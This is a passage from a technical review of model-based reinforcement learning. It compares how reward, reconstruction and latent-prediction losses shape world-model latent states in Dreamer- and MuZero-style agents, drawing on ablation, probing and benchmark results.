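The other compromise drops the decoder and predicts the next latent state, as in DeepMDP. Ni and colleagues put several later agents in this group, including EfficientZero, which adds a latent-prediction loss to MuZero, and TD-MPC, which plans continuous movements. MuZero itself has no such loss, and they list the kind of state it learns as unknown. Latent prediction gives a training signal at every step, as reconstruction does, but the encoder does not have to preserve every pixel. In the corridor, the encoder would distinguish the cells but could still leave out the lamp.

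However, latent prediction alone can cause the latent state to collapse, making it easy to predict because it contains no information. Dreamer's KL threshold guards against the same collapse. The reward loss rules out collapse once rewards vary, but the two losses can conflict during training. Gelada and colleagues found that this conflict kept training in poor local minima for a long time before the model learned a good representation. The usual precaution is a stop-gradient on the target, so that the encoder cannot reduce the loss by making the next state easier to predict. Ni and colleagues prove that this prevents collapse in linear models. In their experiments with nonlinear networks, latent states trained without the stop-gradient lost many of their independent dimensions, and the agents scored lower.

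Ni and colleagues also compared the kinds of state with the rest of the agent unchanged. In simulated movement tasks, they added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the agent's input. As the noise grew, agents that predicted the next observation got worse much faster than agents that predicted the next latent state, as expected under the first view. But agents trained only on value did worse than those that predicted observations, even though they didn't have to predict the noise. The theorems on value equivalence concern only what a model may leave out. A value loss allows the encoder to ignore irrelevant input, but this result suggests that training with that loss may be slow to teach the encoder to do so.

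The order was different in 20 gridworld tasks with partial views and a reward only on success, where predicting observations worked best, predicting latent states came second, and value alone came last. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend latent prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction for tasks with sparse rewards. None of their tasks used the kind of images Dreamer and MuZero learn from, so the recommendation may not apply to those agents.

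### What the disagreement comes down to

Part of the dispute depends on what the agent is for. An agent that will only ever pursue one known reward has no use for information that never affects any value, and Grimm and colleagues proved that it can plan without it. A model that has to serve many tasks, including some not yet specified, may need that information because a later reward could depend on it. MuZero's Atari agents were built for the first case and Dreamer 4 for the second.

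For a single task, proponents of the capacity argument assume that representing irrelevant details, such as the scenery in a driving task, leaves the network less capacity for relevant ones, such as the road. Proponents of the signal argument assume that the network has capacity for both but gets too few informative rewards to learn to represent the relevant details. Both can be right about different agents, and a larger network weakens the capacity argument without affecting the signal argument.

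The two views also allow different kinds of error. A value-equivalent model may contain impossible transitions, as in the gridworld with diagonal moves, as long as the errors cancel in the values of the policies it was trained for, but they may not cancel for a new policy. A model trained on observations is meant to capture the real transitions, which don't depend on the policy, although its data still come from situations that some policy reached. Its typical error is to miss something small that matters.

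It is easier to test whether reward should shape the state when reconstruction already does. If reconstruction alone gives the state everything the reward head needs, placing a stop-gradient between the state and the head should barely reduce performance. If reconstruction leaves out some of that information, the stop-gradient should reduce performance most in games where reward depends on a few pixels.

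## Whether reward gradients help: experiments that stop or reweight them

Two sets of experiments on DreamerV2 seem to give conflicting evidence on whether the reward loss improves a latent state that reconstruction already trains. Stopping the reward gradient hardly changed the agent's average score on Atari, but multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 made the agent learn simulated robot tasks much faster. Both results make sense if the reward loss at its default weight is too weak to change the latent state much, though the tasks and the amounts of data also differed.

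### Stopping one gradient at a time

Hafner and colleagues trained a separate DreamerV2 agent for 200 million frames on each of 55 Atari games. In one variant, a stop-gradient kept the reward loss from changing the latent state, though the reward head still learned. In another, a stop-gradient blocked the reconstruction loss instead, so only the reward, KL and episode-end losses trained the state.

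Without the reward gradient, the score rose on 15 games, fell on 22 and stayed within 5% on 18. If the gradient made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would occur about a third of the time. Without the image gradient, the score rose on 3 games, fell on 51 and stayed level on 1.

Hafner and colleagues also averaged the scores over games in four ways. A gamer score of 0 means random play, and 1 means professional-level play. A record score of 1 matches the human world record, and the clipped version caps this score at 1.

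| DreamerV2 variant | Gamer median | Gamer mean | Record mean | Clipped record mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Reward gradient stopped | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Image gradient stopped | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The gamer mean is the only average that changes much without the reward gradient, and a few games dominate it. In Video Pinball the professional scored only 1,411 points more than random play, so a loss of 400,000 points there would be about 283 gamer units, enough to produce the whole fall in the 55-game mean from 11.33 to 6.18. Removing layer normalization, which rescales activity inside the network, lowered the gamer mean to 5.95 but left the clipped record mean at 0.25. The drop in the gamer mean is therefore poor evidence that reward gradients matter across games. Hafner and colleagues recommend the clipped record mean for this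 reason.

Hafner and colleagues ran a similar comparison with DreamerV3 on 14 tasks from different domains, stopping either the reconstruction gradient or the reward and value gradients together. Their learning curves show that the agent depended mostly on the reconstruction gradient. They take this result as a reason to try pretraining on data without rewards, as Dreamer 4 later did.

The value gradient in this experiment probably came only from the critic's loss on replayed sequences, which has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for its loss on imagined rollouts. In the PyTorch implementation, imagined rollouts start from detached states, so the critic's loss on them cannot change the encoder. If the original agent works the same way, the experiment removed the reward loss and the replayed critic loss together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

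### How small the reward loss is

*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that Dreamer's default weights let reconstruction dominate the training of the state. A color image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, while the reward is a single value. If each value had the same average error, the reconstruction loss would be 12,288 times the reward loss.

In DreamerV2, Ma and colleagues measured a reconstruction loss about two orders of magnitude larger than the reward loss. At a ratio of 100, the average squared error on a pixel value was about 1/123 of the squared error on the reward. DreamerV3's two-hot reward loss is larger than a squared error, but they found it was still about two orders of magnitude below the reconstruction loss on RLBench, another set of robot-arm tasks. The symlog function does not remove the gap either, because it leaves the number of pixels unchanged.

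If the same features help to reconstruct the image and predict the reward, the encoder can reduce both losses together, even when one is much larger. The imbalance matters when reducing one loss interferes with reducing the other. This can happen when the encoder has limited capacity and a detail that determines the reward covers only a few pixels.

A toy calculation shows what happens then. Let a be how strongly the state represents such a detail. The reward loss is lowest at a = 1, the reconstruction loss is lowest at a = 0, and reconstruction has 100 times the weight:

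loss = (w/2)(a − 1)² + (100/2)a²

The minimum lies at a = w/(w + 100). With the default w = 1, a is about 0.01, so stopping the reward gradient, which lowers a to 0, changes the model very little. Raising w to 10 gives a = 0.09, and raising it to 100 gives a = 0.5, a large change. Real encoders are far more complicated, but the example shows why a null result at the default weight is weak evidence about the effect of higher weights.

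### Raising the reward weight

Ma and colleagues tried reward weights of 1, 10 and 100 in DreamerV2 on three tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm manipulates objects. The tasks were to pull a lever up, to pull a handle sideways and to hammer in a screw. Higher weights made the agent learn considerably faster. The best weight was 100 for the lever and 10 for the handle.

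DreamerV2's squared-error reward loss assumes that rewards vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1. Weighting this loss by 100 is equivalent to assuming a standard deviation of 0.1, so an error of 0.1 adds as much to the loss as an error of 1 did before. The default weight hardly penalizes a model for confusing success with failure when their rewards differ only slightly.

The higher weight on the reward loss probably acts mainly by changing what the encoder and the dynamics learn, rather than by making the reward head itself learn faster. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, divides the gradient on each network parameter by a running estimate of that gradient's size. The reward head's parameters receive gradients only from the reward loss, so multiplying this loss by 100 barely changes how fast they move. In the encoder and the dynamics, the reward gradient is added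 to larger gradients from other losses, so multiplying it changes the direction of the update.

To see what the default model got wrong, Ma and colleagues trained all agents on the same fixed set of 250,000 steps from an earlier DreamerV2 agent's whole training run, which included both failures and successes. They then picked an episode in which the default agent failed to lift the lever. Each model was given the first 15 frames and predicted the next 35 from the actions alone. The default model wrongly predicted that the lever would move along with the arm, and it also mispredicted the rewards. The model with a reward weight of 100 correctly predicted that the lever would stay where it was.

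If the model wrongly predicts that moving the arm moves the lever, an imagined rollout rewards the agent for moving the arm without gripping anything, and the actor can learn to do that. The reward head's prediction may even be correct for the imagined scene, since the lever does go up there.

A broader measurement supports the same conclusion more strongly than a single episode chosen for its failure. Ma and colleagues collected 20,000 short sequences, half from agents with the default reward weight and half from agents with a higher one. They trained a separate network to recover the true positions of the task's objects from each model's latent states. The states from models with higher reward weights gave lower errors on held-out sequences, so they contained more accurate information about objects the task depends on. The experiment did not test whether they lost information about anything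 else.

When Ma and colleagues removed the observation loss entirely, the agent did worse and its results varied a lot between runs. The observation loss also helped the reward head predict rewards. They compared models trained with and without it, keeping the reward weight at 100, by having each observe 35 frames and predict the rewards for the next 15. The average squared error was 0.379 with the observation loss and 0.416 without it, a reduction of about 9%.

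### Setting the weight automatically

Since the best weight differs between tasks, HarmonyDream learns it during training. Each of the three losses (observation, reward and KL) gets a scale σ, which the optimizer adjusts together with the network. In its basic form, the contribution of a loss L is

L/σ + log σ

Increasing σ shrinks the first term but raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives −L/σ² + 1/σ = 0, so σ = L on average. Each loss is then weighted by 1/L and contributes about 1, regardless of how many values it sums.

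But this form can give a very small loss an enormous weight. On a task where a four-legged robot learns to run, the reward weight grew so large that the KL loss diverged and the agent's performance suffered. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced log σ with log(1 + σ), which gives the weight

1/σ = 2 / ( L + √(L² + 4L) )

The weight is about 0.0099 for a loss of 100, almost the same as before, and 0.62 for a loss of 1. For a loss of 0.01 it is 9.5, where the basic form would give 100. If the observation loss is 100 and the reward loss is 1, the reward loss therefore gets about 62 times the weight of the observation loss.

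The automatic weight also changes how the reward gradient scales as the reward head improves. With a fixed weight, the gradient of a squared-error loss L = e²/2 shrinks in proportion to the error e. The basic form multiplies this gradient by 1/L, or 2/e², so the gradient grows as the error shrinks, which may be why training became unstable. With the corrected form, the weight for small losses is close to 1/√L, or √2/e, so the gradient stays roughly constant. The reward loss therefore keeps shaping the state for longer than it would at any fixed weight.

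HarmonyDream improved DreamerV2 on all six Meta-World tasks that Ma and colleagues tested. On the two hardest, it succeeded in over 75% of attempts at pushing an object and over 90% at assembling parts after a million steps, while DreamerV2 learned no useful policy. On two RLBench tasks, the success rate rose by 28 and 50 percentage points. The automatic weights also beat hand-picked weights of 10 or 100 on most tasks. Fixing the KL weight at 1 and adapting only the reward and observation weights lowered performance only slightly, so most of the gain came from balancing those two.

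The method also improved DreamerV3 on Atari with 400,000 frames per game, about two hours of play. The mean score over 26 games rose from 108% to 136.5% of the human level, and the median from 42% to 67.1%. Under the 5% rule from the DreamerV2 experiment, about 15 games improved, 4 got worse and 7 stayed about the same. About half of the rise in the mean came from Gopher, where the score went from 4,936 to 13,043, so the mean overstates how general the improvement was. Neither version scored in Freeway, where random play does not score either, so there was probably no reward for a higher weight to amplify.

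These reweighting results come from the team that proposed the method, but designers of Dreamer variants without a decoder had already set high reward weights by hand, typically 100 or 1,000. DreamerPro, one of these variants, uses 1,000, and Ma and colleagues found that automatic weighting made it learn even faster.

### Agents without a decoder

Removing the decoder changes which losses compete with the reward loss to shape the latent state. Three recent agents remove it while keeping most of the Dreamer design. All three train the latent state with the reward, continuation and KL losses, and each adds something to replace reconstruction.

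*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) adds two predictions to DreamerV3. One head predicts value from the latent state, with targets computed from replayed rewards. The other predicts the agent's last action from the previous latent state and the encoder's features of the new image. Predicting the action forces the encoder to represent changes the agent caused, even when the reward is always zero. The model keeps a decoder only so that researchers can see what the latent state contains, and a stop-gradient blocks the decoder's gradients from reaching that state.

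On 20 simulated control tasks with image input, each scored up to 1,000, MuDreamer averaged 784.7 and DreamerV3 averaged 739.6. The difference is modest, and it rests on three runs per task and on scores taken from the DreamerV3 paper. MuDreamer did better on some tasks, such as Reacher Hard (733 against 499), where the target is small, and worse on others, such as a sparse-reward version of a pole-balancing task (582 against 793).

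The difference was much larger when Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds with videos of driving cars. MuDreamer averaged 517.0, while their reimplementation of DreamerV3 averaged 83.6, not far above the 47.9 of random play. In Cup Catch, where the agent has to catch a small ball, MuDreamer scored 904.5 and DreamerV3 scored 27.9. The reason is visible in the decoded images, where DreamerV3 reproduced the background and often lost the robot's body, while MuDreamer kept the body in front of a blurred or single-colored background.

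MuDreamer also removed the added value and action heads, first one at a time and then together, on the plain backgrounds. The average score fell to 628.8 without value prediction, 648.0 without action prediction and 505.4 without both. With both removed, the state learned only from the reward, continuation and KL losses. DreamerV2 with a similar set of losses scored almost nothing on Atari. Much of the difference is probably because the control tasks mostly give a graded reward at every step, although MuDreamer also has a normalization layer that guards against collapse. Since removing value prediction had a large effect, the DreamerV3 experiment, which stopped reward and value gradients together, may have removed more useful signal than the reward loss alone provides.

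*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaces reconstruction with prediction of the encoder's output. The encoder turns each image into a vector of continuous numbers. A predictor estimates this vector from the memory h, before the agent has seen the image, and the loss measures the angle between the predicted and actual vectors. A stop-gradient on the target helps prevent collapse.

Hauri and Zenke tested Dreamer-CDP in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with a million steps of experience. Crafter's score counts 22 kinds of achievement and gives extra weight to rare ones. Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2%, compared with a published 14.5% for DreamerV3 and 7.3% for MuDreamer. Hauri and Zenke suggest that actions are a weak training signal in Crafter, which would explain MuDreamer's low score. However, Dreamer-CDP's total reward was 9.8, compared with 11.7 for DreamerV3, so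 the evidence that it matches DreamerV3 is clearer for achievements than for reward.

When Hauri and Zenke stopped the reward gradient, the Crafter score fell from 16.2% to 12.7%, a larger drop than the standard deviations between runs (2.1 and 1.6 points). Removing the new prediction loss instead reduced the score to 3.2%. As in DreamerV2, the dense signal matters much more than the reward gradient, but here the reward gradient clearly helped at its ordinary weight.

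*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) also trains the state to predict the encoder's output for the next image. Its agent, NE-Dreamer, makes the prediction with a small transformer that reads the history of latent states and actions. The loss increases the correlation between each entry of the prediction and the same entry of the encoder's output, and penalizes correlations with other entries so that the entries do not all carry the same information.

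NE-Dreamer did much better than DreamerV3 on four tasks that require the agent to navigate 3D rooms and remember what it saw. It also beat DreamerPro and R2-Dreamer, which match the state to the current image instead of the next one. All agents had 12 million parameters and 50 million steps of experience. On standard control tasks, NE-Dreamer was about level with DreamerV3. It lost nearly all of its advantage in the rooms when Bredis and colleagues made it predict the vector for the current image, and also when they removed the transformer. These results show that predicting latent states can replace reconstruction on these tasks, but they don't show how much the reward loss contributes, because no experiment stopped the reward gradient.

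### Why the results differ

The amount of data is one possible explanation. DreamerV2 trained on 200 million frames per game, while most of HarmonyDream's Meta-World agents had between 250,000 and a million steps. Given enough frames, reconstruction may capture the details that determine reward, and a stronger reward loss would then only make the encoder learn them sooner. The improvement on Atari with 400,000 frames, one five-hundredth of DreamerV2's data, is consistent with this. But it came from a different version of Dreamer, and from raising the reward weight rather than stopping the gradient.

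Scarce data cannot be the whole explanation, because Ma and colleagues found only marginal gains in Crafter and on most standard control tasks, where agents also train on far less than 200 million frames. Those environments have clean images with prominent objects. The large gains came where the important objects were small, as in Meta-World, or where the scene contained much irrelevant variation, such as random textures and lighting. Scores also rose in Breakout, Qbert and Gopher, the Atari games that Ma and colleagues single out as dependent on small objects.

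Video Pinball, where DreamerV2 did badly even with its reward gradient, is harder to interpret. If the decoder drew background in place of the one-pixel ball, the loss would rise by at most ½ per frame, because pixel values span a range of 1 and the loss is half the squared error. This increase is small compared with the errors on the other 4,095 pixels of the grayscale image. The reward loss at its default weight may have been too weak to compensate.

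DreamerV3 later scored 940,631 in Video Pinball, more than MuZero's 775,304, although it still uses reconstruction and gives the reward loss a weight of 1. So an agent that reconstructs images can score well in a game with a one-pixel object. DreamerV3 has a much larger network, a different KL penalty and a different reward loss, and any of these could explain its score. If reconstruction does miss small objects, stopping the reward gradient should hurt most in games that depend on them. The totals of 15, 22 and 18 games cannot test this because they do not separate games by object size.

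The best supported of the three explanations seems to be that removing a weak signal has a different effect from strengthening it. For the latent state, DreamerV2's stop-gradient experiment compares reward weights of 0 and 1, while HarmonyDream compares 1 with 10 and 100. The measured gap between the losses gives reason to expect a small effect in the first comparison and a larger one in the second, especially with small objects or distracting backgrounds.

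In Dreamer-CDP, however, stopping an ordinary reward gradient did lower the score. Perhaps reconstruction supplies some of the information that Dreamer-CDP has to get from reward. Stopping the reward gradient in DreamerV3 on Crafter would have tested this directly, but Hauri and Zenke did not do so.

None of these experiments compared reward weights of 0, 1 and 100 on the same tasks with both small and large amounts of data. They therefore don't rule out that a higher weight would also have improved DreamerV2's scores after 200 million frames, or that the advantage in Meta-World would disappear with longer training.

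## What the latent state keeps and loses when reward shapes it

An agent's score depends on its actor, critic and training data as well as its latent state. Two agents with the same score can have states that contain quite different information, and the difference may matter only when the scene or the reward changes. Researchers therefore also examine the state directly, usually by training a separate small model to predict known facts from it.

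### How a probe works

The small model is called a probe. The researcher freezes the agent, runs it through recorded episodes, and stores each latent state together with a fact from the simulator, such as the position of a ball. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the episodes to predict the fact from the state, and measures its error on the rest. Because the agent is frozen, the probe can use only information that was already in the state.

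Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained probes on three agents that control simple simulated bodies. DreamerV3 learns from reward and reconstruction, TD-MPC2 from reward, value and latent prediction, and LeWM from latent prediction without reward. They report each probe's error as a percentage of a control's error with shuffled facts, so 0% is a perfect reading and about 100% means the probe extracted nothing useful from the state. In most conditions, errors were 0 to 7% for positions and 3 to 22% for velocities.

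The comparison between agents gives no evidence that reward causes the weaker results on velocity. On a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, with camera images as input, the velocity error was 9.5% for DreamerV3, 11.5% for TD-MPC2 and 10.2% for LeWM, which never used reward. The difficulty seems to come from the images. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received one frame at a time instead of three, the error rose to about 130%, since a single frame doesn't show movement.

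A failed probe is hard to interpret because the fact may be missing from the state, it may be there in a form the probe cannot read, or the probe may have had too few examples. For this reason, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), who introduced LeWM in *LeWorldModel*, use both linear and nonlinear probes. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the state's entries, while a nonlinear probe can also find information that a weighted sum cannot recover. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of the cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear function, which loses no information. Linear probes did poorly on the result, while nonlinear probes recovered everything. So a fact that a linear probe fails to find may well be in the state. The fact is more likely to be missing if a large nonlinear probe fails despite plenty of data, though this is not proof.

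A successful probe shows that the latent state contains the information, but the reward head and the actor may not use it. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) tested both presence and use in two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang used a probe to find the direction in the hidden state associated with a fact such as an object's position, then shifted the state along that direction. The model's predictions changed in step with the shift. Most studies of Dreamer and MuZero don't test whether the information is used.

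### What MuZero's states contain

MuZero is the clearest case of a state shaped by reward, because its reward, value and policy targets all derive from reward. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The true state is only the car's position and velocity. The latent state had four or eight numbers, which they projected to three dimensions to draw.

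The drawings show that MuZero recovered much of the true state space, although no loss trained it to do so. Some situations with nearly the same position and velocity have very different values, because the car needs a long detour to get from one to the other. MuZero distorted the space by placing these far apart and grouping situations with similar values. An agent can therefore learn a good deal about its environment from reward and value, at least when two numbers describe the environment completely.

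De Vries and colleagues computed the latent states of a successful episode in two ways. First they encoded every real observation, and then they encoded only the first observation and unrolled the rest with the dynamics function, using the episode's actions. Although both sequences represented the same events, they separated, and the unrolled states ended up in a different region of the latent space. This happened repeatedly across experiments.

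MuZero's loss compares only predictions, so encoded and unrolled states can represent the same situation differently. Suppose the encoder represents a situation as (1, 0), while unrolling represents it as (0, 1). A reward head that adds the two entries predicts 1 for both, so the loss does not penalize the difference. But a probe or a new reward head trained only on encoded states could learn to read just the first entry, and it would then predict 1 for the encoded state and 0 for the unrolled one. So even if researchers can decode a fact from the encoder's output, that fact may not be available to the search, which works almost entirely on unrolled states.

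The models remained useful even though their unrolled states drifted from the encoded ones. De Vries and colleagues let agents observe the real state only at fixed intervals and rely on unrolling in between. All the agents still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One agent, trained with an extra loss that pulled unrolled states toward encoded ones, managed with no new observation for 200 steps. However, this test used only one run per agent. Across ten runs, the extra loss also made MuZero learn MountainCar faster, but it gave no benefit on a pole-balancing task with frequent rewards.

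In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined larger games by decoding latent states into images. They trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder's loss also trained the latent state, with a weight of 25 on Atari. The images therefore show what a MuZero state can contain when it is also trained for reconstruction, which is probably more than reward alone would preserve.

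For positions from late in training, the decoder drew the stones on the boards correctly and most Atari objects roughly in place, but it left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. When the model was unrolled in the board games, the images stayed accurate for several steps but were blurry after 20. On Atari, the decoded sequence followed the real one when the model started from an observation five steps earlier, which is also how far training unrolled it, but not when it unrolled from the start of the game. In Pong, the error in predicted reward spiked at regular intervals because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong times.

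When a decoder fails to reconstruct an object, the latent state may still contain information about it. In Breakout, the decoded images lacked the ball, but the agent scored about 359 points, which requires returning the ball many times, so its state very likely contained something about where the ball was going. The ball covers so few pixels that a decoder can leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Changing the decoder's weight made the images much better or worse but had no clear effect on the score.

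### Losing details that matter

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained a decoder to reconstruct images from an ordinary MuZero agent's latent state, using a stop-gradient so that the decoder could not influence that state. They compared its images with those from a MuZero agent whose latent state was trained for reconstruction.

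In Chaser, a maze game with enemies, the ordinary MuZero agent's encoded state gave the precise position of the player's character, but after five steps of unrolling the position was no longer precise. The agent with the reconstruction loss kept the position precise. Value equivalence would predict that MuZero drops irrelevant details such as background texture, but the character's position is relevant to almost every decision in a maze. Anand and colleagues conclude that reward alone may be too weak a signal for learning even the parts of the dynamics that the task depends on. They compared images by eye and in only two games, but their scores also support this conclusion.

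Those scores come from Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and were tested on levels they had never seen. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible score, a Q-learning agent, which learns action values without a model, reached 0.36. It reached 0.45 when it also learned a MuZero-style model but didn't plan with it. MuZero reached 0.50. Its score rose to 0.57 with a reconstruction loss, 0.63 with a contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell real future frames from unrelated ones, and 0.64 with a loss for predicting the agent's own future latent states.

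All three added losses helped, and the two that work without pixels helped more. The added losses made almost no difference on new levels when agents had trained on only 10 levels, but the improvement was large when they had trained on 100 or more. Perhaps an agent that has seen only ten levels can rely on details specific to those levels, whatever its state contains. Self-supervised agents also did better on new levels than ordinary agents with the same training score, so faster learning was not the only reason for the gain.

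### When the reward function changes

New levels in Procgen keep the same rules for reward. Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark, to test agents on new rewards. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks, measured their success on unseen tasks, and then trained them on those tasks for another 10 million steps.

| Success rate | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
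|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks, no further training | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| New tasks, after further training | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks, no further training | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| New tasks, after further training | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

MuZero's success rate fell from 97.6% to 26.5% on tasks with new rewards, and adding reconstruction did not reduce the drop. After further training, the agents with reconstruction finished a few points higher, but Anand and colleagues found no benefit from it over that training as a whole. Pretrained agents learned the new tasks faster than agents trained from scratch, so some of what they had learned transferred.

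This result is some evidence against the idea that a richer state prepares an agent for new rewards, but it has several possible explanations. Anand and colleagues suggest that the training data mostly cover what the old tasks required, that gradients from the old tasks make the state over-represent features of those tasks, and that the agent still has to find out what the new reward is. Only the second explanation is about reward shaping the state. If the third is the main obstacle, even a perfect state would have helped little. The further training also updated the whole agent, so the encoder could relearn anything it had dropped.

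A sharper test would freeze the state, label old experience with the new reward, and train only a new reward head and a new policy. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with Dreamer. Its agents explored without a task, driven by bonuses such as one for surprising outcomes. A reward head and a separate policy learned the task from the same experience, while a stop-gradient kept the task's reward from changing the world model. In simulated control tasks with body sensors as input, many of these agents matched agents trained on the task in the usual way. In Craftax, a fast version of Crafter, with images as input, the best one reached 51% of the score of an agent trained in the usual way.

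A reward head can therefore work on a latent state trained without reward, sometimes as well as on one trained with it. Keller and colleagues also tested letting the new reward train the world model. After 500,000 steps of this training in Craftax, their best pretrained agent scored 15.8, while an agent without pretraining scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. The pretrained agent had already explored for 5 million steps without reward, so it needed fewer steps with reward but not fewer in total. Exploration also changes which situations the agent sees, as well as the gradients that train it, so the advantage may come mostly from the data.

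The loss that replaced reward also mattered. Keller and colleagues compared reconstruction with predicting the encoder's next output (NE-Dreamer) and matching its current output (R2-Dreamer). Reconstruction generally worked best for new rewards when the input was images. With body sensors, R2-Dreamer's loss transferred well in some tasks. The image results fit the argument that reconstructing pixels preserves information for rewards not yet specified, although the three agents also differed in their loss weights and extra networks.

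As with the lamp in the corridor example, a new reward head can use only the information that training on the old losses kept in the latent state. For planning, the latent states predicted during unrolling must also retain that information.

### Moving backgrounds and tiny objects

Reconstruction weights objects by their area in the image, so agents trained with it have trouble on tests that require them to leave out a distracting background or keep information about a tiny object.

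In Burchi and Timofte's test with driving videos as backgrounds, MuDreamer beat DreamerV3 and two agents that, like MuDreamer, have no decoder. MuDreamer averaged 517.0, against 445.2 for DreamerPro and 372.8 for an agent based on contrastive prediction. The test used different videos from training, so the agents could not succeed by memorizing the training backgrounds.

The scores on individual tasks suggest that this success depends on frequent rewards. In one task, a cart has to swing up a pole and receives graded rewards on the way. MuDreamer scored 823.0 on it with a plain background and 794.4 with video backgrounds. On a second version, which gives reward only near the goal, Burchi and Timofte report 582.0 with a plain background and 0.0 with video backgrounds, where the other agents scored below 20. Rare rewards also make exploration harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect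 on the latent state, but the result is what one would expect if the encoder has to learn from reward what to ignore.

Reward prediction gives the encoder no gradient toward representing features unrelated to reward, such as the background, but it doesn't remove them either. Removing them takes a separate penalty, which in Dreamer-style agents is mainly the KL loss. Burchi and Timofte saw this effect when they increased the weight of the term that makes latent states easier to predict. The decoded images sometimes showed the floor and the robot's shadow as flat areas of color. The average score on plain backgrounds also fell from 784.7 to 603.9, so the stronger penalty probably removed useful information too.

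Other methods use reward to sort information more explicitly. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Task Informed Abstractions trains two models to reconstruct the image together and penalizes one for containing anything that predicts reward, which leaves that model with the details irrelevant to reward. Denoised MDPs keeps only information that the agent can control and that affects reward. This can discard information the agent needs, such as the path of a falling rock that it cannot control but must dodge to protect its reward. *CausalDreamer* cites later theoretical work showing that a policy needs all the information relevant to reward, including what the agent cannot control.

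*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMC-Subtle, a benchmark that adapts five standard control tasks to test agents on tiny objects. It shrinks the ball in a catching task to a twelfth of its size, the width of a pole to a twentieth, and the target for a robot arm to a third. The rewards and movements stay essentially the same, so a drop in score should come from the difficulty of seeing the object.

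R2-Dreamer did substantially better than DreamerV3 and the other agents on these tasks, while on the standard versions it was only about level with them. It has no decoder. A linear layer turns the latent state into a vector with as many features as the encoder's output, and a loss compares the two vectors over a batch of images:

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between feature i of the first vector and feature j of the second, and α is 0.0005. As in NE-Dreamer's loss, the first sum favors matching features and the second penalizes redundant ones. Before computing correlations, the method rescales each feature to the same spread, so a feature that represents a tiny ball counts as much as one that represents the whole background. The rescaling probably explains the advantage over a pixel loss, though Morihira and colleagues did not test it separately.

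DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer give the reward loss the same weight, so the ordinary reward loss was evidently too weak to make up for what reconstruction missed. This agrees with HarmonyDream, where a higher reward weight made the latent states represent the task's objects more accurately.

Training a latent state to ignore irrelevant changes can also make it lose small details that matter to the task. Many agents without a decoder train on randomly shifted images so that their states ignore small changes. Adding such shifts to R2-Dreamer made almost no difference on the standard tasks but clearly lowered its scores on DMC-Subtle, where success depends on a few pixels. R2-Dreamer's own loss may have the opposite weakness, because it gives every feature equal weight and so would preserve a passing car in the background as well as a tiny ball. Morihira and colleagues expect their method to cope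 with moving backgrounds but leave the test to future work.

Both problems can occur together. The robot-arm task has an easy version with a large target and a hard version with a small one. With driving videos in the background, MuDreamer scored 914.4 on the easy version but only 13.5 on the hard one, where random play scores 7.4. With a plain background, it scored 733.0 on the hard version. A smaller target also makes reward rarer, so the encoder gets the least training signal from reward when the target is hardest to find.

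### Collapse when there is no reward

If the data contain no reward, the reward head and the value function are correct when they always predict zero, even if the latent state has collapsed to the same value for every observation. Latent prediction doesn't penalize this collapse either.

Other losses do penalize a constant state. Their cost follows from their definitions:

| Loss | Cost of a constant state when every reward is 0 |
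|---|---|
| Reward and value prediction | 0, the minimum |
| DreamerV3's KL terms | at their floor, with no gradient |
| Distance between predicted and actual next latent state | 0, the minimum |
| Reconstruction | the variance of the pixels around the average image |
| Contrastive choice among N equally likely frames | ln N |
| R2-Dreamer's correlation loss with D features | D, because every correlation is 0 |
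| Predicting the agent's last action | the uncertainty about which action it took |

The action loss preserves information only about what the agent's actions change. If four actions are equally common, an encoder that always outputs the same state has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. The encoder can lower this loss by representing how the agent's body moves, but not by representing a lamp that the agent never touches.

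Training may not collapse the latent states even when the loss permits it. An encoder that receives no gradient keeps its random initial weights, and a random encoder still distinguishes many images. The risk of collapse is greater with latent prediction, because its loss falls when all states become alike. The usual stop-gradient on the target makes collapse less likely but doesn't train the encoder to keep information.

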